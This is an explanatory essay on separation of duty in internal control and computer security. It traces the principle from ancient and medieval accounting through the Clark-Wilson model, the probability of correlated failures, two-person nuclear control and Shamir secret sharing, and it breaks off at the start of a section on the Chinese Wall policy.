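# Separation of duty as a security principle

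## What separation of duty requires and where it comes from

Separation of duty is a rule of internal control and information security. It requires different actors to carry out the critical steps of a task, so that no one actor can complete a harmful act or make an unnoticed error alone. Accountants usually call it segregation of duties. Companies apply the rule to purchases and payroll, banks to large transfers, software firms to the release of new code, and armed forces to the launch of nuclear weapons.

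The usual example is a purchase. Someone authorises an order to a supplier, someone records that the goods have arrived, someone records the supplier's invoice, and someone authorises payment, which should happen only if the order, the delivery and the invoice agree. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, used this example in their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper with the findings of a workshop held to debate it.

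Suppose one clerk does all four, and has a bank account in the name of a supplier that does not exist. The clerk orders $8,000 of office chairs from this supplier, records that they arrived, enters an invoice for $8,000 and pays it. In the books, the delivery adds $8,000 to the company's inventory and $8,000 to its debts. The payment then takes $8,000 off both its debts and its cash. The entries balance, total assets are unchanged, and an order, a delivery record and an invoice support the payment. An auditor who checked only the records would find nothing wrong, even though the chairs do not exist.

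If a different person handles each step, the clerk can still place the order, but the worker at the loading dock records no delivery because no chairs arrive. The person who authorises payments then has an order and an invoice but no matching delivery record, and does not pay. To get the money, the clerk would have to persuade the dock worker to make a false entry, which is collusion, a separate problem. Separating the steps also catches honest mistakes. A clerk who does everything may copy the quantity from the order into the delivery record without counting, but a dock worker whose whole job is to count deliveries will probably notice if ten chairs are missing.

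### Actors, permissions and roles

An actor is anyone or anything that performs a step and that the system can distinguish from other actors. It may be a person, a program or an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools). A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of object, such as recording a delivery or approving a payment. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as clerk or approver, that an administrator gives to actors. When one actor prepares a transaction and a different actor must approve it, the first is the maker and the second is the checker. For example, a bank employee who enters a transfer is the maker, and the colleague who must release it before any money moves is the checker.

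Roles matter because people change jobs. At the 1987 workshop, a group of auditors and computer scientists wanted to replace "user" with "job function" in many of Clark and Wilson's rules. People would then get access only through their jobs, and the organisation chart would show who may do what. The workshop also repeated accountants' general rule for dividing these permissions, which is that one worker has access to the assets, another keeps the records of those assets, and a third authorises transactions.

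Separation of duty fails if one person can act as two. Clark and Wilson raised this problem in comments that Katzke and Ruthberg printed after the workshop, asking how a computer could tell that two registered accounts belong to the same person. The only remedy they saw was to apply separation of duty to registration as well, with two people taking part whenever anyone registers a new user. Even this can fail, because nobody shows a birth certificate to get a computer account, and some people manage to obtain several passports. Strict checks also reduce privacy, since a single identifier for each person lets an observer connect everything that person does. The workshop's group on identity recognized the same conflict between separation and privacy, and favored separation "for the moment".

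### Before computers

Officials divided the handling of public wealth long before anyone wrote down a reason for doing so. In Middle Kingdom Egypt (about 2050 to 1780 BC), the state collected taxes in kind, much of them in grain. *Accounting and redistribution* (Ezzamel, 2002) reports that one scribe calculated what a taxpayer owed from the measured harvest, and another compared the figure with the assessment lists before collection. Model granaries from a tomb of the period show a staff of ten, in which three labourers measure the grain and four seated scribes with document boxes record it. The others are a doorkeeper, an overseer and an assistant.

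It is tempting to see the modern rule here, and accounts of auditing's history sometimes tell a neater story in which two scribes kept independent records of each royal granary while a third compared them. Some caution seems right. The models show who worked in a granary but not how they divided the duties, as Ezzamel notes, and most of the administrative records are lost. Ten people may share a job simply because it is a big job. (Nor did division always work. Ezzamel cites a case from the later New Kingdom in which senior priests and scribes together embezzled temple revenues for nine years.)

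Rome is a clearer example. In *Discussant's Response to An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development*, Anderson (1976) describes a system in which the Senate controlled public revenue and spending, officials called censors could order payments but did not hold the cash, and other officials called quaestors received and paid out the money.

The English word "control" is a contraction of "counter-roll", a duplicate roll that a second official kept so that others could check the entries on the original. Mepham (1986), in *Accounting control*, traces the word and the practice through medieval administration. According to Mepham, the Normans brought the system to England, where it became a major feature of the Exchequer, the royal office that collected and audited the king's revenue. Richard Fitz Nigel described the Exchequer's procedures in about 1179.

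The best account of why the Exchequer kept its offices apart comes from a much later writer, the judge Sir Geoffrey Gilbert, who died in 1726. When someone paid money in, a teller took it, wrote a parchment bill for the sum, and threw the bill down a pipe into another room, the Tally Court. There a cutter notched the sum into a stick of wood, and the auditor of the receipt wrote the contents of the bill on the same stick. A clerk entered the bill in a book, then checked the book against the stick as another official read the stick aloud. Officials called chamberlains then split the stick lengthwise. The payer took one half as a receipt, the chamberlains kept the other, and the auditor carried off the bill.

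Each part of the procedure guarded against a particular kind of fraud. The auditor used the bill to charge the teller with the money, so a teller who wrote a bill for a payment that never came in would owe the Crown that sum. A payer who wanted credit had to bring the stick back and have the chamberlains join it to the half they had kept, which a forged stick would not fit. The office that decided how much someone owed was entirely distinct from the office that took the payment. Gilbert says this was so "that there may be no Collusion" to let anyone off for less than was due. The division here was plainly deliberate, which the Egyptian evidence cannot establish for the earlier case.

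Jones (2008), in *Internal control, accountability and corporate governance*, goes further and finds that most of today's internal controls already existed in medieval England, including in the twelfth-century Exchequer. Jones searched the medieval material using a modern list of control categories, which makes matches easier to find. Gilbert wrote more than five centuries after Fitz Nigel and may describe refinements that the early Exchequer lacked. Still, Anderson also reports that the early Exchequer kept three independent records and compared them at the end of the year, so the core of the practice looks old.

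These examples all concern the money of rulers. Merchants added a different safeguard, double-entry bookkeeping, which records every sum twice, once on each side of the accounts, so that a mistake in one entry creates an imbalance. Anderson dates the first evidence of it to Genoa in 1340 and the first treatise, by the mathematician Luca Paciolo, to Venice in 1494. Double entry guards against arithmetic errors, but not against a bookkeeper who makes two false entries that agree, as in the chair fraud.

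The growth of companies in nineteenth-century Britain led to laws on checking private accounts. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 provided for auditors, though not independent ones, and for decades auditors checked every entry, mainly to find fraud. Alternatively, a company's own staff could check one another in the course of their work, which accountants came to call "internal check". This appealed to auditors because, where one clerk's work routinely proved another's, they could test a sample of entries instead of reading them all. Auditors were slow to adopt this approach. Anderson found that they still checked everything in the early 1900s, and the British and Canadian auditors who had begun to sample by 1930 paid little attention to their clients' controls. A paper on the views of the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes how reliance on internal check had grown, citing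 articles and books from 1939 to 1943. It already uses the broader term "internal control" as well, and Hay (1993), in *Internal Control*, compares the meanings that professional bodies gave that term between 1949 and 1988.

### Two keys

Computer scientists came to the idea through a different problem. By the 1970s many people shared one machine, and designers had to stop them from reading, altering or blocking one another's data. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so in 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that experience had shown to reduce the number of flaws and the damage they do. They described these principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

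One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles is separation of privilege, which holds that a mechanism that needs two keys to unlock it is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. They credit the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. The two keys can be kept in different places, with different people, organisations or programs responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose what the lock protects. Their examples are a bank safe-deposit box, a weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command, and a computer file that changes only if two users agree.

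Saltzer and Schroeder let programs as well as people hold keys. Twelve years later, Clark and Wilson wanted separation rules to cover only people. The difference comes partly from what each pair feared. Saltzer and Schroeder worried that a program could have a flaw or be compromised by an attacker, and a second program with its own key limits the damage. Clark and Wilson worried about fraud such as embezzlement, which only people commit because it requires a motive.

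Separation of privilege also differs a little from what the accountants had in mind. It requires two keys to open one door, whereas the purchasing example has four different steps, with a different person doing each. Writers have since conflated the two ideas. Smith (2012), who traced what became of the 1975 principles, found separation of privilege under many names, "sometimes morphing into" segregation of duties, often with identical definitions and examples. Smith's own textbook uses the term separation of duty and defines it as breaking a critical task into elements that separate individuals or entities perform.

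The clerk who paid for imaginary chairs is a difficult case for "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975). The paper defines a violation as something that happens against the wishes of whoever controls the information. The biggest complication, according to the paper, is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. The clerk is such a user, because the company authorised this person to order, record deliveries, enter invoices and pay. The clerk bypasses no access control, and the harm comes from combining the four permissions.

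### Integrity instead of secrecy

Clark and Wilson addressed this gap. In the mid-1980s, computer security was defined mainly by the US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or "Orange Book", which specified what a computer must do to keep classified information from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that integrity matters more than secrecy in the data processing that businesses use to run operations and keep track of assets. Integrity means that the data are correct and that nobody can corrupt them by fraud or mistake. An employee who can alter a company's ledger can do more harm than a competitor who reads it, because the employee can use false entries to steal the company's money.

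In their comments after the workshop, they asked readers not to make the military-commercial divide a central issue, because armies also need correct records and companies also have secrets. They had hoped that a single system might serve both sectors.

Their proposal rests on two practices that they took from accounting. One is separation of duty. The other is the well-formed transaction: nobody may alter important data freely, but only through fixed procedures that keep the data consistent and write a log from which an auditor can reconstruct what happened. Double-entry bookkeeping is the model. A payment program that takes $8,000 out of cash must also take $8,000 off the company's debts, and it must do both or neither. An employee can run the program but cannot open the cash balance in an editor and type a new number. (One of Clark and Wilson's rules, E2, ties each user to particular programs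 and particular data.)

The argument for well-formed transactions works like a proof by induction. If the data are valid at the start, and every permitted procedure leaves valid data valid, then the data are still valid after any number of procedures. To establish the starting point, Clark and Wilson added a procedure that checks whether the data are valid at the time it runs. Strictly, the check is hardly necessary for the proof, since one could begin with an empty system, which contains no corrupt data. They wanted it anyway, and compared it to balancing the books once a year even though good controls have been in force all along. When somebody observed that such a check is needed only if one does not trust the rest of the method, they agreed that in practice one does not. They also counted the check as another instance of separation of duty, because anyone who wants to hide a corruption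 must now subvert two distinct procedures.

The workshop's assurance group doubted that the induction was sound "for any but toy systems". It asked whether a group of well-formed transactions is itself a well-formed transaction, which many of the experts there thought was the hardest step. The participants as a whole judged the Clark-Wilson scheme a useful first approximation that was neither fully consistent nor complete.

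### The books and the storeroom

Even a flawless induction would not have stopped the clerk, because every entry in the chair fraud is well formed. The delivery record adds equal amounts to inventory and debt, the payment subtracts equal amounts from debt and cash, and the log accurately records both.

Clark and Wilson's distinction between internal and external consistency explains the need for separation of duty. Data are internally consistent when the records agree with one another, for example when debits equal credits and the inventory total equals the sum of its parts. A program can test this because everything it needs is inside the computer. Data are externally consistent when the records agree with the world, so that 80 chairs in the inventory file means 80 chairs in the storeroom. A program has only the data that somebody entered, so it cannot test this. A barcode scanner at the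 dock does not change this much, since a person still operates it.

Clark and Wilson use separation of duty to enforce external consistency, though they acknowledge that it does so indirectly. The computer cannot check what is in the storeroom, but the company can divide the entries among several people, each of whom handles a different part of the real transaction. One person acting alone then cannot make the records internally consistent but false. For the same reason, Clark and Wilson thought the most basic separation was between the person who creates a procedure and the person who runs it. A programmer who did both could write a payment program that produced balanced entries for chairs that do not exist.

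Periodic checks have to reach outside the computer for the same reason. The workshop's group on reality, which discussed how well a system corresponds to the world, wanted every check to include an internal balancing and an external test, such as counting the items in a storeroom's bins. It wanted two or more people to carry out the external test independently. Accountants already do something similar when they write to a customer or supplier to confirm that a transaction took place.

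The approach does not work when there is nothing external to compare the data with. Clark and Wilson mention weather and election forecasts. Until the predicted day comes, nobody can check such a forecast, and it is hard even to say what integrity would mean for the data. Clark and Wilson suspect that their model works best where an external reality is part of the context.

They also called separation of duty probably the least understood part of the model. A program can verify that different users performed the steps of a purchase if someone has specified which steps belong together, and they thought a system might enforce this much. But separations differ in strength. In the most primitive kind, two people perform the same operation, as when two typists key in the same form. A better kind gives people different parts of the task and conflicting motives. For example, a storekeeper who will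 have to answer for missing chairs has good reason not to sign for chairs that never came. A computer could not work out who had a motive to cover for whom, so they left that judgement to human assessors.

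## Why a second actor lowers the risk

A dock worker can stop the chair fraud without suspecting anything, simply by recording no delivery. This protection depends on several facts about the purchase, though, and a company can lose it while still collecting two signatures on every form. The argument for separation of duty has five premises:

1. The harm needs several steps.
2. Different actors hold the permissions for those steps.
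3. There is no other route to the same result.
4. The actors rarely go wrong together.
5. The later actor can see that something is wrong and is free to refuse.

If all five are true, an actor who goes wrong cannot finish the job alone, and the next actor will probably not finish it for them.

### When a premise is false

Some harms take only one step. An employee who is allowed to read the customer list can copy it and sell it, and there is no later step to assign to a colleague. Sometimes a company can add a step, such as a second signature on a cheque. *Design Principles*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, describes company cheques for more than $75,000 that are valid only if two officers sign. The two keys that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended add a step in the same way.

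A single actor may hold all the permissions an action requires. *Design Principles* gives the example of Berkeley versions of Unix, where a user can switch to root, the account with power over everything, only by knowing the root password and belonging to a group called wheel. These conditions stop an ordinary user who has stolen the password, but an administrator who meets both can still act alone.

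In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri give a general form of the requirement, in which at least k different users must cooperate to complete a task of n steps. Because k can be smaller than n, the argument does not need a different person for every step. A company that enforces the requirement through permissions must ensure that no k − 1 users together hold every permission for the task. For Clark and Wilson's four-step purchase, Li et al. suggest requiring at least three users and also forbidding whoever orders the goods from authorising the payment.

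Both conditions matter. Suppose Alice orders and pays, Ben records the invoice and Carol records the delivery. No two of them have all the necessary permissions between them, so the purchase needs all three, but Alice both chooses the supplier and decides whether to pay. If Ben pays and Alice records the invoice instead, the same three people can handle the four steps and meet both conditions.

Timing can defeat the rule as well. Li and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who places an order, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for that order without ever having held both permissions at once. They suggest clearing unfinished orders before removing the permission to order, or keeping a history of who did what on each order.

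All of this counts only the permissions that somebody has listed, and there may be other routes. A clerk who cannot authorise payments may be able to change the bank account number in a genuine supplier's file, so that properly approved payments go to the clerk. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a certain file in any way. This means checking O'Hara's access today, but also whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, a clerk who can edit the list of approvers can become an approver. Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised use a "negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because somebody would have to think of every threat. So although a company can test the other premises fairly directly, it can only search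 for other routes and fail to find any.

Two actors can fail for the same reason. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage. When an accident destroyed that part, the aircraft lost all its hydraulics. Similarly, two approvers who rely on the same faulty spreadsheet can make the same mistake.

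An approver who sees only a supplier's name and an amount cannot tell a real purchase from a false one. An approver who does notice a problem may notice it too late. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) points out that a check meant to reveal errors helps only if someone can still correct them before they do damage. An approver may also notice a problem in time but say nothing. In their review of checking at a British nuclear operator, Watson and Sides found that people checking the work of someone who outranked them might not raise concerns.

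### Fraud and honest error

Separation of duty aims to prevent fraud and catch mistakes, and an arrangement that helps with one may do little for the other.

Suppose a clerk means to order 80 chairs and types 800. The supplier sends 800, the dock worker counts 800, the invoice is for 800, and the company pays. Everyone after the clerk did their step correctly, but the company has 720 chairs it doesn't want. These separate steps would have stopped the clerk from paying for chairs that didn't exist, but they missed this error because nobody compared the order with what the company needed. Two typists who key in the same invoice have the opposite weakness. They catch each other's typing errors but miss a false invoice, because both will type its false figures correctly.

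A thief looks for gaps, so preventing fraud depends heavily on who holds the permissions and on closing other routes. A weak barrier may be enough to prevent an honest mistake, because the person making it is not trying to get round the controls. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that many widely used commercial systems could not stop a determined user from reaching every piece of data, but often had features to prevent mistakes. Those features might make it likely that any breach was deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder still thought it wrong to say that the systems provided any security.

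Catching mistakes depends more on the later actor's independence and ability to see the problem than stopping fraud does, because a dock worker can stop a fraud without noticing it. There is little evidence on how often people notice mistakes. Watson and Sides found nothing on how well the checks used in the nuclear and energy industries work. They also cite a review that found too little evidence to support or reject double-checking when giving medicines. A large proportion of the human failures recorded at the nuclear operator involved checks, but those records leave out the errors that checkers caught, so they do not show that the checks were useless.

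### Going wrong together

The benefit of a second actor depends on how often both go wrong at once. Suppose each goes wrong with probability p. If their failures are independent, both go wrong with probability p². For the general case, give each actor a variable that equals 1 if that actor goes wrong and 0 otherwise. Each variable has variance p(1 − p), and their covariance is the probability that both go wrong minus p². The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, so

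P(both go wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

Dividing by p gives the probability that the second actor goes wrong when the first already has, which is p + r(1 − p). The formula applies equally to people, programs and AI models. With p = 1%, it gives these results:

| Correlation r | Second goes wrong, if the first has | Both go wrong | Expected double failures in 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 |
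| 0.05 | 6% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.143 | 15% | 0.15% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.5% | about 50 |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 100 |

One actor working alone would fail on 100 of the 10,000 payments. An independent second actor cuts this to 1, but if the two actors' failures have a correlation of only 0.1, the second actor cuts it to 11. Greater care by each actor does not remove the effect of this correlation. When the correlation r is much larger than each actor's failure rate p, the chance that both fail is roughly r times p. If both actors become ten times as reliable, so that p falls from 1% to 0.1%, and r stays at 0.1, double failures fall about elevenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the actors were independent.

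Engineers who study operators in nuclear plants have long used an equivalent formula. A 1983 handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) defines five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that a single equation covers all five. The chance that the next action fails is a weighted average of its ordinary failure rate and certainty, and the weight on certainty is the degree of dependence. If both actions have the same ordinary failure rate, this weight equals r. The handbook set the weight at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%, which are five of the six rows in the table.

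The handbook gave no documented basis for these values and recommended that others revise them when data became available, but analysts used them unchanged for four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate them from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of successive actions ranged from about 20% to 100% dependence, mostly well above the handbook's "low" and "moderate" levels. These figures probably overstate the dependence between two people, because one student performed both actions in each pair. They are also uncertain, because each rests on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 runs, and the list includes only pairs with at least one double failure.

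Dependence can also pass from one person to another. According to guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, two actions are likely to fail together when both come from the same mistaken mindset about the situation, and new information can break the link. A check is probably not independent if the checker stands beside the operator, knows and trusts the operator, and uses no form. This suggests that r can be lowered if the second actor works at another time and place, uses a form, and starts from separate evidence. Watson and Sides list being told the expected result among the reasons that checks fail, so the first actor should not disclose it to the second.

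Each extra checker working beside the operator helps less than the one before. The NRC guidance tells analysts to assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker of this kind and at least high dependence for a third, unless they can justify less. Suppose the operator and each of three checkers would fail 1% of the time on their own. If all four were independent, an error would get past everyone once in 100 million times. If the first checker is independent and the other two have the minimum dependence in the guidance, it happens about once in 130,000 times.

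For fraud, r depends less on chance, because a dishonest clerk can recruit a dishonest approver.

### How many people hold the permission

The figures of 1% and 0.01% apply to one particular person and one particular pair. In practice, a company may let ten people approve payments so that somebody is always available. If each can act alone and is dishonest with probability 1%, independently of the others, the company's risk is the chance that at least one of them is dishonest, which is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

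If any two of the ten must agree, a fraud needs at least two dishonest people. The chance of that is about 0.43%, compared with 9.6% for at least one. It is still 43 times the 0.01% for a single pair, because ten people form 45 pairs. The company can reduce it further by dividing the ten into five makers and five checkers. A fraud then needs a dishonest person in each group, which has a chance of about 0.24%. If a hundred people hold the permission and any two can act, the chance rises to about 26%, so a two-person rule is a weak defence if the company hands out the permission freely.

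After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American nuclear sites came under pressure to hire more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the danger. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains part of Sagan's reasoning with aircraft engines. Each extra engine makes it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that at least one catches fire and brings the aircraft down. Similarly, each new guard makes it more likely that at least one is working for the attackers. When Ghaffarzadegan simulated the hiring of guards, security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target. The model assumes that infiltration becomes easier as the guard force outgrows the site's ability to supervise it, so the fall illustrates Sagan's argument but is not separate evidence for it.

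Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force also makes a two-person rule possible, since a small one may not have enough people to keep two at every critical post. The numbers above support both positions. Ten guards who can each act alone pose a greater risk than one guard (9.6% against 1%), but ten guards under a two-person rule pose a smaller risk (0.43%). Bunn adds that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule, which would lower the risk for ten guards to about 0.01%.

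The number of holders does not affect honest mistakes in this way. A payment passes through two people whether the company has two approvers or two hundred, so any additional approvers have no chance to make a mistake with it.

### What a second approval costs

Approvers can also refuse sound payments by mistake. If each one independently refuses 5% of them, requiring two approvals blocks 9.75% of sound payments (1 − 0.95²), and requiring three blocks about 14.3%. Correlated mistakes lower these figures, because the approvers tend to refuse the same payments. Two approvers who always agree block only 5%, but then the second adds no safety.

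Adding a spare approver can greatly reduce the share of sound payments blocked by mistake, while only slightly raising the chance of approving a bad one. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of n named actors must agree before an action takes effect (cryptographers can build such a rule into a key). Suppose each approver wrongly refuses 5% of sound payments and wrongly approves 1% of bad ones, independently of the others. If a company has two approvers and both must agree, it blocks 9.75% of sound payments and approves 0.01% of bad ones. If three approvers review every payment and any two are enough, it blocks only about 0.7% of sound payments but approves about 0.03% of bad ones, because three different pairs could now approve a payment.

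A second check is worth its cost only if mistakes are expensive enough. Suppose a maker gets 100 out of 10,000 payments wrong, and an independent checker misses 1% of the wrong payments and refuses 5% of the correct ones. The checker catches 99 mistakes and holds up 495 correct payments, about five for every mistake caught. If a typical mistake is a $20 overpayment that the supplier will refund, the company would do better without the checker.

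A common objection to separation of duty is that it slows work and dilutes responsibility. When the rule slows work, people who want to get the work done may defeat it. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers are the ones who prop open locked doors with waste baskets. Similarly, an approver who leaves a password with a colleague before going on holiday gives one person both halves of the task. Sharing responsibility can dilute it because each person may count on the other to be careful, and there is evidence that checkers relax when someone else also checks.

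The best reply is to use the rule only for steps whose harm is large or hard to undo. *Design Principles* requires the second signature only above $75,000, and holds that any extra burden from a security mechanism must be "both minimal and reasonable". Where a loss is easy to repair, it may be enough to know that it has happened. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a stolen battle plan, which does little harm if its owners learn of the theft in time to make a new one. (They add that computers rarely used this approach, since a clever attacker can erase the signs of a break-in.)

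Using the rule less often also helps with diluted responsibility. At the nuclear operator that Watson and Sides studied, two-person checks had become a superficial routine, which also made operators take the more important independent checks less seriously. Giving the two people different tasks helps too, because neither can then leave the work to the other.

A threshold has a weakness, because one person can still commit fraud by keeping payments below it. The $8,000 order for imaginary chairs falls far below $75,000, and one officer could split a $140,000 payment into two cheques of $70,000. A company that sets a threshold therefore needs a cheaper check below it, such as auditing a sample of small payments and searching for large ones that somebody has split.

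## Two-person control, split keys, least privilege and conflict-of-interest rules

People often confuse separation of duty with two-person control, and also with split keys, least privilege and the Chinese Wall rule on conflicts of interest. Under two-person control, two people approve the same step. If two officers must sign every cheque above $75,000, both look at the same cheque and answer the same question. Separation of duty gives different steps to different people, as when one person orders office chairs and another counts what arrives. A company could adopt all four of the other rules and still pay a clerk who invoices it for chairs that don't exist.

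### Two people at one step

Under two-person control, two people carry out the same step together, or one does it while the other watches, and neither may do it alone. This suits cases where a single step can cause the harm, because that step cannot be split between people. The best-known example is the handling of nuclear weapons.

In the 1950s, the United States sometimes gave a single airman access to a nuclear weapon. Ikle, in *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, recalls that such a person could have set off an unauthorised detonation alone. Ikle had analysed the problem at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, and recommended coded locks and two people in charge of critical controls at all times. General Curtis LeMay heard of the study and pushed every recommendation through. (Ikle writes that the weapons had no safety locks until 1957. This looks a little early, because Wellerstein (2018),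 in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, dates the memorandum proposing the locks to October 1958.)

In American missile silos, two officers must turn two keys, which are too far apart for one person to reach both in the time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. This controls only the last step, since the President can order a launch without anyone else's approval. The officers check whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Separation of duty would require a second official to approve the order itself.

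The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) contains the current rules for handling the weapons. Both members of a team must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong act promptly, so an untrained bystander does not count as the second person. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. It is a violation for one person alone to have the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happens. In a team of three or more, someone may use a lavatory out of the others' sight if it gives no access to the weapon.

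The Air Force uses both two-person control and separation of duty for the seals that reveal whether anyone has opened a weapon component. Only two-person teams may install the seals, and other people must store and account for them. Two-person control alone would not stop a pair who did both jobs from opening a component, taking a fresh seal from the stock and changing the count to match.

Two-person control can also be the stricter rule. When the dock worker unloads chairs alone, the company has separated ordering from receiving, but it has no second worker on the dock who would see the first put two chairs in a van.

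Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm certain identifications made by remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing data such as images of their faces with a database. The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Even then, a system already on the market will generally come under these rules only if its design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), though systems meant for public authorities follow a separate rule.

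Two people who check the same facial-recognition match may well make the same mistake. Suppose a camera matches a passer-by with the photograph of a wanted man who looks very similar. The resemblance that caused the false match may also mislead both people, so the second catches fewer errors than an independent checker would. Separating the duties would give the second person different evidence, such as the passer-by's identity papers.

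### Split keys and k-of-n signing

The Air Force sometimes lets one person watch an entrance alone. During maintenance at a missile launch centre, for example, the crew may remove all the critical components and secure the entrance with two combination locks. Nobody may know both combinations, and this split knowledge replaces the constant presence of a second person.

A split key is a secret divided among several holders so that no one of them can use it alone. Doing this with ordinary locks quickly becomes impractical. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five must be unable to open at least one lock. No two groups can share that lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open the cabinet. There are 462 groups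 of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist must carry 252 keys, one for each group of five that leaves that scientist out.

Shamir's scheme uses geometry instead of locks. Two points determine a line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of Alice, Ben and Carol should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, whose height at x = 0 is 7. Alice gets the line's height at x = 1, Ben at x = 2 and Carol at x = 3.

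With ordinary arithmetic, the heights would be 11, 15 and 19, and each might leak something about the secret. If Alice knew that the slope was positive, she could infer from her 11 that the secret was below 11. Shamir therefore counts as if on a clock with a prime number of hours, larger than both the secret and the number of holders. On a clock of 13 hours, numbered 0 to 12, 15 becomes 2 and 19 becomes 6. The last column shows the shares from a second line with the same secret and a slope of 9.

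| Holder | x | Share from y = 7 + 4x | Share from y = 7 + 9x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Carol | 3 | 6 | 8 |

To recover the secret, Alice and Ben take their shares from the first line and subtract hers from his. The result is 2 − 11 = −9, which is 4 on this clock, so the slope is 4. Going one step back from Alice's share gives the secret, 11 − 4 = 7. Alice learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. A secret of 0 would fit her share if the slope were 11, a secret of 1 would fit if it were 10, and so on for all 13 possible secrets. Since the slope was random, all 13 are equally likely.

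A rule that needs three holders uses a parabola, because three points determine one, and a k-of-n rule uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. In Shamir's example, a company gives each executive a card holding one share of the key that signs its cheques. A signing device can rebuild the key from any three cards, and it destroys its copy after signing, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a signature.

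This guarantee concerns the number of shares, so it ensures that several people take part only if a different person holds each share. Shamir suggested that a company could give its president three shares, so that the president can sign alone. One person can also gain enough shares unintentionally, if an administrator keeps everyone's cards in a drawer, or through an attack, if an intruder controls two of the holders' computers. Whoever chose the line also knows the secret from the beginning. In another common form of k-of-n signing, each holder has a complete key and software counts the signatures, but it cannot verify who used each key. Thieves have stolen large sums of cryptocurrency from accounts that required several signatures.

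People who leave the company with their shares are another problem. If Alice resigns and keeps a copy of her share, and Ben does the same a year later, together they have the cheque key. Shamir's remedy is to issue new shares of the same secret. After the company switches to the second line, Alice's old share of 11 and Ben's new share of 12 give a slope of 1 and a secret of 10 instead of 7. But if Ben also kept his old share, the two can still find 7, so to be safe the company would have to change the secret.

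A split key can work as designed and still not separate duties. Suppose one clerk orders the chairs, records their delivery and enters the invoice, and two honest officers then combine their key shares to sign the payment. The officers sign because the three documents agree, but the clerk wrote all three, so their agreement doesn't show that the chairs arrived.

### Least privilege

Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, gives each actor only the permissions its work needs. A clerk who enters invoices has no reason to read the payroll, so the company withholds that permission. Someone who steals the clerk's password then cannot read the payroll either.

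Suppose a small charity employs Dana to buy its supplies. Dana orders goods, records deliveries, enters invoices and authorises payments, and has only the four permissions needed for these tasks. Dana cannot change salaries, look up donors' addresses or register new users. An auditor checking for least privilege would find no permission to remove, because Dana needs all four to do the job. Dana could still make the charity pay for chairs that don't exist, because the job covers every step of a purchase.

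Least privilege limits people's permissions to what their work requires, but it doesn't determine how that work is divided. To separate the duties, the charity has to change the work first, perhaps by having the office manager record deliveries and the director authorise payments. Dana then no longer needs two of the four permissions, so under least privilege the charity should remove them. If the charity rewrites the job descriptions but leaves the permissions unchanged, the duties aren't separated in practice, because Dana can still use all four permissions.

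The charity could also make the opposite mistake by dividing each purchase among four people but letting all of them download the donor list. Any one of them could then sell the list, even though none could complete a false purchase alone.

Least privilege can weaken a check if it is applied too strictly. An administrator might let the director see only a supplier's name and an amount, because authorising a payment requires nothing else. But the director's work includes catching false purchases, so the director should also be able to see the order, the delivery record and the invoice.

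### The Chinese Wall

An analyst at a financial firm who advises two competing companies learns the secrets of both and could use one client's plans to help the other. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned the usual remedy, a Chinese wall, into a formal model. At the time, the British Stock Exchange's requirements for such walls had the authority of law.

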